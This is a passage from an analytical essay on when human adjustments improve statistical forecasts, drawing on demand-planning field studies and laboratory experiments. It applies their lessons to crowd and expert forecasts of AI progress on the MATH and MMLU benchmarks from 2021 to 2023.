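The published paper still reports that smaller adjustments often damaged accuracy. Fildes and Goodwin wrote more cautiously that small adjustments did not materially improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, but could do relatively little harm because they were small. They objected mainly to the wasted time. That is a good reason for a company with thousands of products to stop making small adjustments, but it matters much less to someone forecasting six benchmarks.

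### Why planners adjusted so much

Fildes and Goodwin suspected that some planners adjusted forecasts to show that they were doing their job, because many of the changes were tiny. A consultant told them that people at review meetings tend to adjust more of the early forecasts, then let the rest through because they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting. This is an anecdote, but a company could easily check whether forecasts that came earlier on the agenda were adjusted more often.

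Another explanation is that planners treated noise as a signal. They explained every bump in the sales graph, for instance by saying that customers had stocked up ahead of a price rise, and they also had an explanation for why customers had not done so the year before. Fildes and Goodwin compare them to a news channel that, in December 2003, used the capture of Saddam Hussein to explain a rise in the price of US government bonds and, half an hour later, a fall. A person who can explain every past movement will probably be too confident about predicting the next one. Psychologists have studied this tendency, and the related illusion of control, mainly in the laboratory.

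Fildes and Goodwin suggest that the optimism comes from people's ordinary tendency to expect good outcomes and from the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. Optimism raises sales forecasts, but it is less clear which way it would push forecasts of AI progress, since a high score may be good news to one forecaster and bad news to another. The finding that people should distrust their upward adjustments may therefore not apply to benchmarks, although the finding that they adjust too far might.

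Fildes and Goodwin also criticise the planners for focusing too much on recent sales. One company never fitted its models to data more than three years old, because "back then the trends were different", but nobody had tested whether this was true. Sometimes planners used only the last six months. But in the working paper, adjustments in the same direction as the latest movement in sales improved accuracy most, reducing the median error by 6 points after a rise and by 12 after a fall. Adjustments against the latest movement made little difference. Fildes and colleagues guess that the event the planner had in mind was already affecting sales, in which case the latest figure was useful evidence.

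The planners also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because the software gave them no reliable comparison of their errors with the baseline's. Three of the four systems let them write notes on their reasons, but they did this too haphazardly to be able to explain past adjustments from the notes.

### How the error measure changes the verdict

Franses and Legerstee found that experts in a pharmaceutical company adjusted around 90% of the forecasts, according to Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*. In a 2010 paper, they concluded that expert-adjusted forecasts of product-level sales were no better than the model's, whereas adjustments at the three manufacturers improved accuracy on average. But Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, point out that Franses and Legerstee based this conclusion on squared percentage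 errors, which a few products with very low sales can dominate.

Percentage errors also make upward adjustments look worse and downward adjustments look better. Suppose the baseline is 100 units and a planner raises it to 150. If the company sells 200, the miss shrinks from 100 units to 50, and the percentage error falls from 50% to 25%. If it sells only 50, the miss grows from 50 units to 100, and the percentage error rises from 100% to 200%. The miss changes by 50 units in both cases, but the percentage error falls by 25 points in the first and rises by 100 in the second. Upward adjustments increase the error when sales turn out low, and dividing by low sales makes the percentage larger.

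Davydenko and Fildes proposed a different measure. For each product *i*, they divide the average absolute error after adjustment by the average absolute error of the baseline, giving a ratio *r*ᵢ. They then combine the ratios as

exp(Σ nᵢ ln rᵢ / Σ nᵢ),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of forecasts for that product. This is a weighted geometric mean, and a result below 1 means that the adjustments helped. The logarithms matter because an ordinary average of ratios is lopsided. If adjustment halves the error on one product and doubles it on another, the ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which looks like a loss. The geometric mean is 1.

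They tried the measures on an extended set of records from one of the four companies, a supplier of household and personal care products. The records covered 412 products and 4,779 adjusted forecasts. Planners had raised 71% of these forecasts.

| Measure | Raised forecasts | Lowered forecasts | All adjusted forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean percentage error (extremes trimmed) | 31.0% → 40.6% | 48.7% → 30.1% | 34.5% → 37.2% |
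| Median percentage error | 25.5% → 20.7% | 23.9% → 17.3% | 25.0% → 20.0% |
| Geometric mean of error ratios | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Share of adjustments that helped | 53.5% | 66.1% | 57.1% |

These planners' adjustments made the forecasts worse overall on the mean percentage error, but reduced the baseline's error by 10% on the geometric measure. Downward adjustments did far better than upward ones on both measures, so the difference between directions doesn't come only from the choice of measure. But the claim that upward adjustments made this company's forecasts worse does seem to come from that choice. On the geometric measure they brought a small gain, perhaps too small to justify the time spent on them.

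The same caution applies to the manufacturers' 10-point loss from upward adjustments in the original study, which also used percentage errors. The study's evidence of optimism is more reliable. After an upward adjustment, 66% of the manufacturers' final forecasts were too high, and calculating that share doesn't involve dividing by sales.

### Promotions

Promotions were the main reason for adjusting forecasts at every company in the original study except the pharmaceutical one. They are also a good test of whether planners improve forecasts when they have extra information, because the simple baselines included no information about future promotions.

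Trapero and colleagues examined managers' adjustments at a manufacturer in 2013. According to Feddersen and Cleophas (2024), in *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, the adjustments could improve accuracy during promotions, particularly when the baseline forecast did not account for promotions. Fahimnia and colleagues, summarising the same study, add that managers often adjusted by too much, which reduced accuracy. This agrees with the 2009 findings on upward adjustments but limits the rule about adjustment size, because managers overshot even when they had real information about a promotion.

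Fahimnia and colleagues report that a 2019 study by Van den Broeke and colleagues found that adjustments made closer to the sales date tended to be larger and more often upward, but were not consistently more accurate. Planners presumably know more shortly before the date than months earlier, so if size reliably reflected better information, these later adjustments should have been more accurate.

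A company can also include promotions in its baseline forecast. Abolghasemi, Eshragh and colleagues (2019) did this for two large Australian food and drink companies in *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events*. Their model sorted past promotions by how much they had increased sales, and used these categories to forecast the effect of future ones. It was more accurate than the companies' existing practice, which relied heavily on judgment. The planners were right that promotions mattered, but the model used the same information better, much as the quarterly models did in the comparison with CPB. With promotions in the baseline, planners can limit their adjustments to events that have no useful history.

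### Adjusting machine-learned forecasts

Planners can easily improve on simple smoothing methods when something unusual is about to happen. A machine-learned baseline may already use prices, discounts, holidays and the weather, so planners have less to add. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied such a system at a large European retailer, using 30 million forecasts for 2019, each for one product in one store on one day.

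*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked, reports that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and that only half of the changes improved them. On average, the planners did not improve accuracy. Large downward adjustments were generally more accurate than large upward ones, such as doubling the forecast, which were more common but often inaccurate.

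This supports the 2009 finding about direction but contradicts the simple form of the rule about size, because large upward adjustments at this retailer were a warning sign. The planners tended to overcompensate for discounts and weather that were already in the system's forecast, which is the double counting described at the start. When the same planners knew about something the system's forecast left out, such as a local event or a competitor's move, their chance of improving the forecast rose above 70%.

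The quality of the baseline also affects how much people change it. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it moved from a traditional model to an AI-based one. Users made smaller adjustments as the forecasts improved. A large adjustment can therefore be a reaction to a poor baseline rather than a sign of important news, and a poor baseline would also make the adjustment more likely to help.

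Another retail study differs from the macroeconomic pattern, in which the benefit of judgment generally faded at longer horizons. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a field experiment with machine-learned forecasts in which human judgment helped most when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and least when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. A forecast of next year's best score on a new benchmark has a long horizon and high uncertainty, so neither result applies directly.

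### Six studies in one analysis

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) is the broadest check so far, applying one analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones typically helped, particularly when they were large.

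Companies differed widely around this average. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier draft of the analysis, report a range of 16.5% to 84.4% across the datasets, apparently for the share of products on which adjustments added value. Asking whether planners improve forecasts in general may not be very useful if the answer depends so much on the company.

The 2025 analysis is less favourable to planners than the 2009 study in one important way, because it found only weak evidence that they made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond instead to cues with little or no bearing on the outcome. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mentioned that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt an adjustment. Such an error may be worth responding to if it marks the start of a lasting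 change, as Hendry and Clements argued for economic models, but much of the time it is noise.

### Do large adjustments help because they are large?

Planners choose which forecasts to change and how far to move them. Fildes and Goodwin think this explains why large adjustments improved forecasts more than small ones. Making a large adjustment takes courage, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, so planners do it only when they have a very good reason. On this account, the forecast improves because of the planner's reason rather than the size of the adjustment, so doubling every small adjustment would not help.

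The four companies' data can't properly test this explanation. Fildes and colleagues had no direct measure of how reliable the planners' information was, so they used the size of the adjustment as a stand-in. They found that large adjustments, which they classed as "high reliability", did better. Planners may have made large adjustments when they had good information, but the result would be the same if size mattered for some other reason.

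Some of the pattern would appear even if planners handled every piece of news equally well. Suppose a planner learns of an event that will add 2 units to sales and correctly raises the forecast by 2. Sales also vary unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 20 units. If that variation follows a normal curve, sales will end up above the original forecast only 54% of the time, so the adjustment will appear to have gone the wrong way in 46% of cases. If the event adds 20 units and the planner correctly raises the forecast by 20, the adjustment will appear to have gone the right way 84% of the time.

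The benefit of an adjustment also grows with its size. The small adjustment lowers the average squared error from 404 to 400, and the large one from 800 to 400. So the manufacturers' 55% for small upward adjustments does not prove that their planners were tinkering, though many may have been. The retailer's 36% is different because noise of this kind can't push a well-informed planner's figure below 50%, but adding safety stock to a sales forecast easily could.

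There is some evidence that an adjustment's size was not what made it helpful. At all four companies, bias tended to increase with the size of the adjustment, so planners gave too much weight to news that they thought important. The low *k* for upward adjustments also supports this. Large upward adjustments went in the right direction more often than small ones, but many of them would have been better if smaller. For benchmark forecasts, this means that a move of 20 points away from a trend line deserves no extra trust because of its size and needs a reason that justifies a change of about 20 points.

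The manufacturers' planners generally adjusted the baselines where the model was weaker. The baselines they left alone had a median error of 13.6%, compared with about 20% for those they changed. But the mean error of the unadjusted baselines was 60.5%, because planners also left alone some of the worst forecasts in the data. Repeating the previous month's sales would have improved many of those and reduced the mean error to 37.5%.

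One way to avoid the selection problem is to vary who may adjust forecasts. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, ran a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where an algorithm used forecasts to decide how much stock to hold. They found that allowing merchants to override the forecasts raised profits by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. This is better evidence that judgment can be valuable than any comparison of the forecasts people chose to change. But the experiment measured profit rather than accuracy, and its result reflects both which forecasts the merchants overrode and how they changed them, so it doesn't settle whether large adjustments are better than small ones.

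Recording the reason for each adjustment would let an analyst compare large and small adjustments made for the same reason, which would help to separate the effect of good information from the effect of size. In a survey of 149 forecasters, mostly American, 69% said that their companies kept such a record. Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed recorded reasons effectively.

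## Experiments on people who are shown a forecast and may change it

Company records can't show what planners would have predicted without the software. In an experiment, researchers can randomly choose who sees the software's forecast. They can also invent the sales figures, so they know what the best possible forecast was. But most participants are students or online workers with at most a few dollars at stake.

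Experiments can test whether people forecast better when they see a baseline forecast, and whether their changes improve on it. These questions are easy to confuse, but people can forecast better with a baseline than without one and still do worse than if they had copied it.

### Sales disturbed by occasional promotions

In *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, Goodwin and Fildes (1999) gave people time series with a regular pattern that special events, such as promotions, sometimes disturbed. Some participants also saw a statistical forecast of the regular pattern. They varied the complexity of the pattern, the amount of noise and how well the available cue predicted an event's effect.

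The sensible way to use such a forecast is to leave it unchanged in normal periods and add the expected effect of the promotion in periods that have one. Instead, participants often changed the statistical forecasts when these were highly reliable and ignored them when they would have been an ideal starting point. Seeing a forecast improved their accuracy only under some conditions.

Nearly twenty years later, *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations* (De Baets and Harvey, 2018) found much the same problem. De Baets's doctoral thesis, *Allowing for promotion effects in forecasting* (2016), gives the details. In the first experiment, 153 students at University College London looked at 40 graphs, each showing sales over 50 past periods. Bars marked the periods with promotions, which were either 10% or 40% of the total. The students predicted sales for the next two periods,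 one of which had a promotion planned. The thesis doesn't mention any payment for accuracy.

One group saw only the sales and promotions. A second group also saw past and future forecasts from a smoothing method applied to the raw sales. For a third group, the researchers removed the effects of past promotions from the data, so the method predicted what sales would be without a promotion. In the instructions, the researchers explained how the method treated promotions and told participants they could choose whether to follow its forecasts.

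The table compares the first and third groups with the third group's baseline. It shows average absolute errors in units sold; sales were around 300 units in a normal period. De Baets measured the errors against the ideal forecast, so they exclude random noise in the sales.

| Period to forecast | Past periods with promotions | People without a baseline | Baseline alone | People shown the baseline |
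|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 29.9 | 7.7 | 24.4 |
| Normal | 40% | 35.1 | 3.9 | 28.7 |
| Promotion | 10% | 34.5 | 77.1 | 31.1 |
| Promotion | 40% | 33.5 | 76.0 | 30.1 |

Seeing the baseline reduced people's average error from 33.3 units to 28.6. In promotion periods, their adjusted forecasts were much more accurate than the baseline, because they knew about the promotion and the baseline didn't account for it. In normal periods they had no extra information, and their changes led to errors of 24 to 29 units, when copying the baseline would have given an error of 4 to 8. The group whose baseline came from the raw sales did about as well overall, with an average error of 28.8.

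De Baets explains this by anchoring. Students seem to have started from the average of all past sales, promotions included, and then adjusted too little from there in either direction. In all three groups, forecasts were too high for normal periods and too low for promotions. Lawrence and O'Connor (1992), in *Exploring judgemental forecasting*, had found that anchoring on the long-term average could describe people's forecasts of series without a trend. Exponential smoothing could also describe those forecasts, so the evidence for anchoring isn't conclusive.

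The students seem to have anchored on a number they had worked out for themselves from the graph, rather than on the baseline on the screen. The baseline made their forecasts less scattered but did not remove the bias.

In a second experiment, 50 students saw a baseline that already included the effect of the planned promotion and were told so, which means they could have copied it every time. The bias almost disappeared, with average forecasts within 3 units of the ideal. But the average absolute error was still 22.8 units, and in normal periods it was around 20, much larger than the baseline's error. The random scatter was 83% of its level in the first experiment.

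Some of that scatter may come from the method, because the students entered forecasts by clicking on a graph, although a box showed them the cursor's position. De Baets also suggests that people make small changes to feel the forecast is theirs, or to keep in practice.

A better baseline doesn't always help this much. In *Human vs Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru (2023) gave 123 people and five language models, including GPT-4, either a simple sales forecast or an advanced one that accounted for promotions. The advanced forecasts did not consistently make either the people or the models more accurate.

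### Too much weight on one's own forecast

In *Judgemental adjustment of initial forecasts* (Lim and O'Connor, 1995), participants made a forecast, saw a statistical one, and could then revise their own. De Baets describes one of the three experiments, which used statistical forecasts with three levels of reliability. The least reliable was a no-change forecast, and the middle one used a damped method. The researchers made the most reliable one by averaging the damped forecast with the actual outcome, which halves every error. After each round, participants saw their final forecast, the statistical forecast and the outcome.

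The statistical forecasts improved accuracy, and the more reliable ones improved it more. But participants gave too much weight to their own first forecast, even when the statistical forecast was nearly perfect. Despite the feedback, they did this more as the experiment went on. Software intended to help them decide did not improve their performance.

A little algebra shows how costly this can be. Suppose the final forecast is

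*w* × own forecast + (1 − *w*) × baseline,

and that neither is biased and their errors are unrelated. If the person's errors have variance σ²ₚ and the baseline's have variance σ²_b, the weight that minimises average squared error is

*w*\* = σ²_b / (σ²ₚ + σ²_b).

If the person's typical error is twice the baseline's, *w*\* is 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2, and any weight below 0.4 improves on the baseline. An even split (*w* = 0.5) makes the average squared error 25% larger than the baseline's. The ratio *k* = *w*\*/*w* is then 0.4, below the break-even value of one half.

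People sometimes neglect even perfect advice. In a 1995 experiment by Gardner and Berry, which De Baets cites, people controlling a simulated system could ask for advice that was always correct. They asked for it on 44% of occasions, and those who asked followed it 73% of the time, so people used the advice about a third of the time.

Later results are more encouraging. In De Baets and Harvey (2020), *Using judgment to select and adjust forecasts from statistical models*, 161 people made a forecast, saw a model's forecast and could then revise their own. Better models influenced them more, and with experience they followed the good models more readily. In a separate experiment, 191 people chose the model they thought performed best, and their choices were more accurate than an average of the models.

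Lim and O'Connor found the opposite about experience. De Baets and Harvey attribute their result to people's ability to learn from visual records of the models' past performance. That may explain the difference, but Lim and O'Connor's participants also saw past errors, so a track record may not always be enough.

### Rejecting an algorithm after seeing its errors

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to choose a person's forecasts over more accurate ones from an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) tested whether seeing an algorithm's mistakes causes this tendency. Participants had to rely on either a statistical model or a person for all the forecasts that counted, rather than adjust a baseline.

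In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory used application data to predict how business students had ranked in their class. First, some saw how accurate the model was on 15 students, some made the 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for ten official forecasts. They received $10 for an hour-long session, plus $1 for each official forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

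The model wasn't very accurate, missing by 22 percentiles on average, but participants missed by 27. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. People who had seen neither the model's performance nor their own rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 for people who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

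The researchers found the same effect among 410 online workers who ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, although the workers' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. They repeated the experiment exactly with 1,036 people because similar earlier studies had shown weaker results, and the effect held. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% chose it if they had not seen its errors, and 55% if they had.

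Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the repeated experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected it to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6. But people who had seen both forecasters' results still estimated the model's average error at 6.5 ranks and their own at 8.3. Seeing the model's errors made them less likely to bet on it, even though on average they knew it was better.

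Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw a suggested figure and could revise their guess. Everyone saw the same figure, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

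weight on advice = (revised guess − first guess) / (suggested figure − first guess).

On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it, the average was 0.45 when people believed the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it came from other people.

The results conflict less than the titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Most participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 studies also chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) point out in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Logg and colleagues compared algorithmic advice with other people's advice, whereas most of the 2015 studies compared the algorithm with the participant's own forecast. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm and their own estimates, the preference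 for algorithms weakened too. A weight of 0.45 on the advice still leaves more than half on the person's first guess, so people can prefer algorithmic advice to human advice and still rely too much on their own judgment.

The kind of human adviser probably also matters. The human advisers in the weight-guessing experiment were ordinary people, but earlier research by Önkal and others, which Dietvorst and colleagues cite, found that people gave more weight to human experts than to statistical methods.

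Logg and colleagues found that people who made forecasts at work relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. An experienced AI forecaster who has seen trend lines fail seems more likely than most participants in these experiments to dismiss a new one.

### The effect of allowing small changes

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its forecasts. In the first study of the 2016 paper, 288 people used nine facts about each of a set of high school students to predict the student's percentile on a mathematics test. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants knew that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They received $10 for an hour in the laboratory and could earn up to $5 more for accuracy.

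The researchers randomly varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it. Of the participants who could not change the forecasts at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

An earlier manuscript of the paper reports two further studies with online workers, who earned $1 and a bonus of up to 50 or 60 cents. The first, with 1,040 people and the airline task, had similar results. The second, with 816 people, returned to the mathematics test and varied the limit on changes:

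| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

So people wanted some control but hardly cared how much. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who could make limited changes were also more accurate, because more of them used the model. There is little reason to think the changes themselves helped, since participants had no extra information. In the airline study, people who could completely overrule ten forecasts were no more accurate than those who could change nothing.

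Choosing the forecasting method may give people a similar sense of control. *Human judgment*, a textbook chapter, describes laboratory experiments in which users of forecasting software were more likely to accept its forecast if they could choose among several methods.

Another group in the 288-person study saw every model forecast and could use it however they liked. Their forecasts were 8 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 19 for people who didn't see it. The model's forecasts clearly influenced them, perhaps more than the baseline influenced De Baets and Harvey's students. One possible reason is that nine facts about a student suggest no obvious percentile, while a graph of past sales lets people form their own estimate. A forecaster looking at a benchmark's past scores can also form their own estimate, much like De Baets and Harvey's students.

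### Underestimating exponential growth

The students' sales series had no trend, but scores on a new benchmark can rise quickly, and people are bad at extending rapid growth by intuition. In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index's values for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to predict its value five years later. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the same growth would take it to about 22,000. About two thirds of the participants predicted less than a tenth of that.

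A person who adds the last increase of 93 each year gets 613, less than 3% of the correct answer. An answer of 2,200, a tenth of the correct figure, corresponds to growth of about 70% a year, while the index has been growing by about 170%. Errors in the growth rate compound, so even a moderate one makes the forecast very inaccurate.

Later research has supported this result. Wagenaar and Timmers reported in 1978 that giving people more data points did not improve their extrapolations. In 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans tended to think coronavirus cases grew linearly.

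If this bias also affects AI forecasts, people who extend a trend by eye should forecast too low when growth is exponential, as with METR's time horizons, or when a benchmark is still in the early part of its S-curve. Near the ceiling, the same bias should make their forecasts too high. For example, if a score rose from 80% to 90% in a year, repeating the increase gives 100%, while a straight line on the log-odds scale gives about 95%.

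However, a forecast below the trend doesn't prove this bias, because the forecaster may have a good reason to expect growth to slow, such as a shortage of computing power. Showing people a fitted curve should help, since they don't have to extrapolate themselves, but only if they are willing to believe a number that looks much too high.

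## Professional forecasters on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict the best score on four AI benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate forecasts. Steinhardt had helped create two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, within the previous year, so there were very few past scores for fitting a baseline.

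MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, and a model has to produce the exact final answer. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave 20 of the problems to university students. One who disliked mathematics solved 40% of them, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Random guessing scores 25%, and in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) estimated that experts would score about 90%. The other two benchmarks test computer vision. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests how well a model classifies small images altered to fool it.

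Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years with more money for the later ones. Forecasters entered a probability distribution rather than a single number. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by reporting the probabilities they believe. With 60 to 70 participants, the average prize was about $20 per benchmark per year. Because the pool was fixed, anyone who shared a good argument helped their competitors.

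In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a participant recalled that Hypermind plotted the current scores. Neither the participant nor Steinhardt mentions a fitted trend. The forecasters may well have started from the latest score, but there is no sign that they adjusted a trend baseline.

### The first results

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Position in the forecast distribution |
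|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Lower tail, inside the interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Upper tail, inside the interval |

Two of the four outcomes fell outside the 90% intervals, compared with about one in ten expected from a well-calibrated forecaster. Progress was faster than expected on three benchmarks and slower on CIFAR-10.

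The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text and released on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous best score was about 7%. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high, and a no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right. The best score on a new benchmark rises in steps, and one step can be larger than all earlier gains combined, so a single date is a poor test of a point forecast.

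Low pay and Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a distribution people could enter, might explain some of the error. But Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought it very likely that the MATH result would have fallen above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, around $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score using software without such limits. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

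Specialists would probably have done no better than the forecasters. When the contest opened, Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected a score of 52% on MATH by 2025, and he was unsure whether his own range would have reached 50%.

### What a trend would have predicted in August 2021

Forecasters had only one record score on MATH to fit a trend to. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested two OpenAI models, and the older one, GPT-2, got the best result, 6.9%. The much larger GPT-3 got at most 5.6%, partly because the researchers could not give it the extra training on mathematics exercises that GPT-2 received.

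They did publish a trend, but it related scores to model size instead of time. The smallest GPT-2, with 0.1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored 5.4%. The largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. Size had grown 15-fold, so each tenfold increase brought

(6.9 − 5.4) / log₁₀(15) ≈ 1.3 points.

At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases in model size, to about 10³⁵ parameters, the figure given in the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and concluded that large gains would need new algorithms.

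To turn the size trend into a forecast for June 2022, someone would have had to guess how large the record-setting model would be. Suppose they had guessed perfectly. Minerva had 540 billion parameters, 360 times as many as the largest GPT-2, which gives

6.9 + 1.28 × log₁₀(360) ≈ 10.2%.

Fitting the same two scores on the log-odds scale gives a forecast of 11.6%. Both forecasts are slightly worse than the crowd's 12.7%, even though they use information that wasn't available when the crowd made its forecast.

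Extrapolating from model size failed because the methods changed. In the 2021 tests, having GPT-2 write out its working before the answer had lowered its score from 6.9% to 5.3%. Minerva also wrote out its working, but its developers had trained it on far more mathematical text, and they took the most common answer from many attempts. According to *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), this voting alone added almost 17 points, while making the model almost nine times larger added 7 points.

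MMLU had a little more history. Steinhardt's scores from its leaderboard include 43.9% for GPT-3 in July 2020 and 48.9% for UnifiedQA, a specialised question-answering model, in October 2020. A straight line through these two scores reaches 90% in June 2022, as does a log-odds line with a floor of 25%. But a forecaster in August 2021 could also see that months had passed without a new record. Including those months, the record had risen by 5 points in 13 months, and extending that slower rise gives 53% for June 2022.

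The leaderboard also lists a score of 53.9% for a fine-tuned GPT-3, dated July 2020 like the 43.9% score. Lifland recorded a best score of just under 50% in notes from the contest, so the fine-tuned result was probably not public yet. Using its listed date would make the trend completely flat until December 2021.

The MMLU data are therefore consistent with any baseline from 53% to 90%, a range that includes both the crowd's forecast of 57.1% and the outcome of 67.5%. Model size would not have been a useful guide, because DeepMind's Chinchilla, which set the June 2022 record, had 70 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. For each of the two vision benchmarks, the contest's own record has only one earlier score, which is not enough to estimate a slope.

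The no-change forecast, the one simple rule that needs no slope, would have missed by 43.4 points on MATH and 18.6 on MMLU, compared with the crowd's 37.6 and 10.4. So the forecasters were more accurate than no-change on both benchmarks, and no extrapolation that was clearly reasonable at the time would have beaten them on MATH.

The forecasters might have done better if they had used the history of other benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in the MMLU paper that models passed human performance on GLUE, a set of language tests, within a year of its release, and essentially matched human performance on the harder SuperGLUE after about a year. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

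People may overestimate how often benchmarks are solved quickly because they remember the ones that were, and the MATH paper gave reasons to think MATH was different. Both points support a low median, but they are much weaker reasons to give a score of 50% almost no chance. A forecaster could have kept the crowd's 12.7% as a median and still put a tenth of the probability above 40%.

Looking at the MATH problems, which anyone could have done in 2021, would also have helped. One forecaster who had relied on the paper's description downloaded the dataset after Minerva's result and found that a large share of the questions were routine exercises.

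### The second round

Metaculus, a site where the public makes forecasts, then posted the MATH and MMLU questions for 2023 to 2025 with the same rules. The text of *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* included the latest score, 67.5%, and a note that it fell well outside the earlier forecasters' intervals. The MATH question included a similar note with its latest score, 50.3%. Metaculus users therefore saw one score for each benchmark and a warning that the earlier forecasts had been too low, but no fitted line.

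Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, he calculated a trend for each benchmark and explained why he departed from it. This is closer to judgmental adjustment than anything else in the two rounds, although he made the baseline himself.

For MATH, he estimated that the record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021. At that rate, it would reach 85.1% by June 2023. (The rise took almost 16 months, so the rate was closer to 2.7 points a month, which would give 83%.) Scores on other benchmarks had often jumped and then slowed, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of the pace he had estimated, which gives 71%.

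He also estimated how much each possible improvement might add. A better way of choosing among the model's answers might add 8 points, more training on mathematics 5, and better prompts 3 to 5. Assuming a large company tried, he expected a gain of 21 points, which again gives 71%. He allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress. The Metaculus median was 74%, so he raised his own to 73%.

His forecast of 73.0% was 12.1 points below his baseline of 85.1%. The outcome was 69.6%, so the adjustment cut the error from 15.5 points to 3.4. A log-odds baseline would have been even higher, at 88%.

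His MMLU forecast is harder to score, because two adjustments cancelled. The record had risen by about 1.2 points a month, and extending this from 67.5% gives 82%. Steinhardt expected only three quarters of that pace. But he also knew that Minerva far outscored Chinchilla on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test. A model with the strengths of both would score

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 ≈ 74.2%,

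so he used 74.2% as his starting point. After allowing for the chance that no new record-setting model would appear, he settled on a median of 82%, the same as the plain trend. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. His estimate without any slowdown, 89%, would have been closer.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Straight line, at Steinhardt's rates | 85% | 82% |
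| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus median, July 2022 | 74% | about 82% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% |

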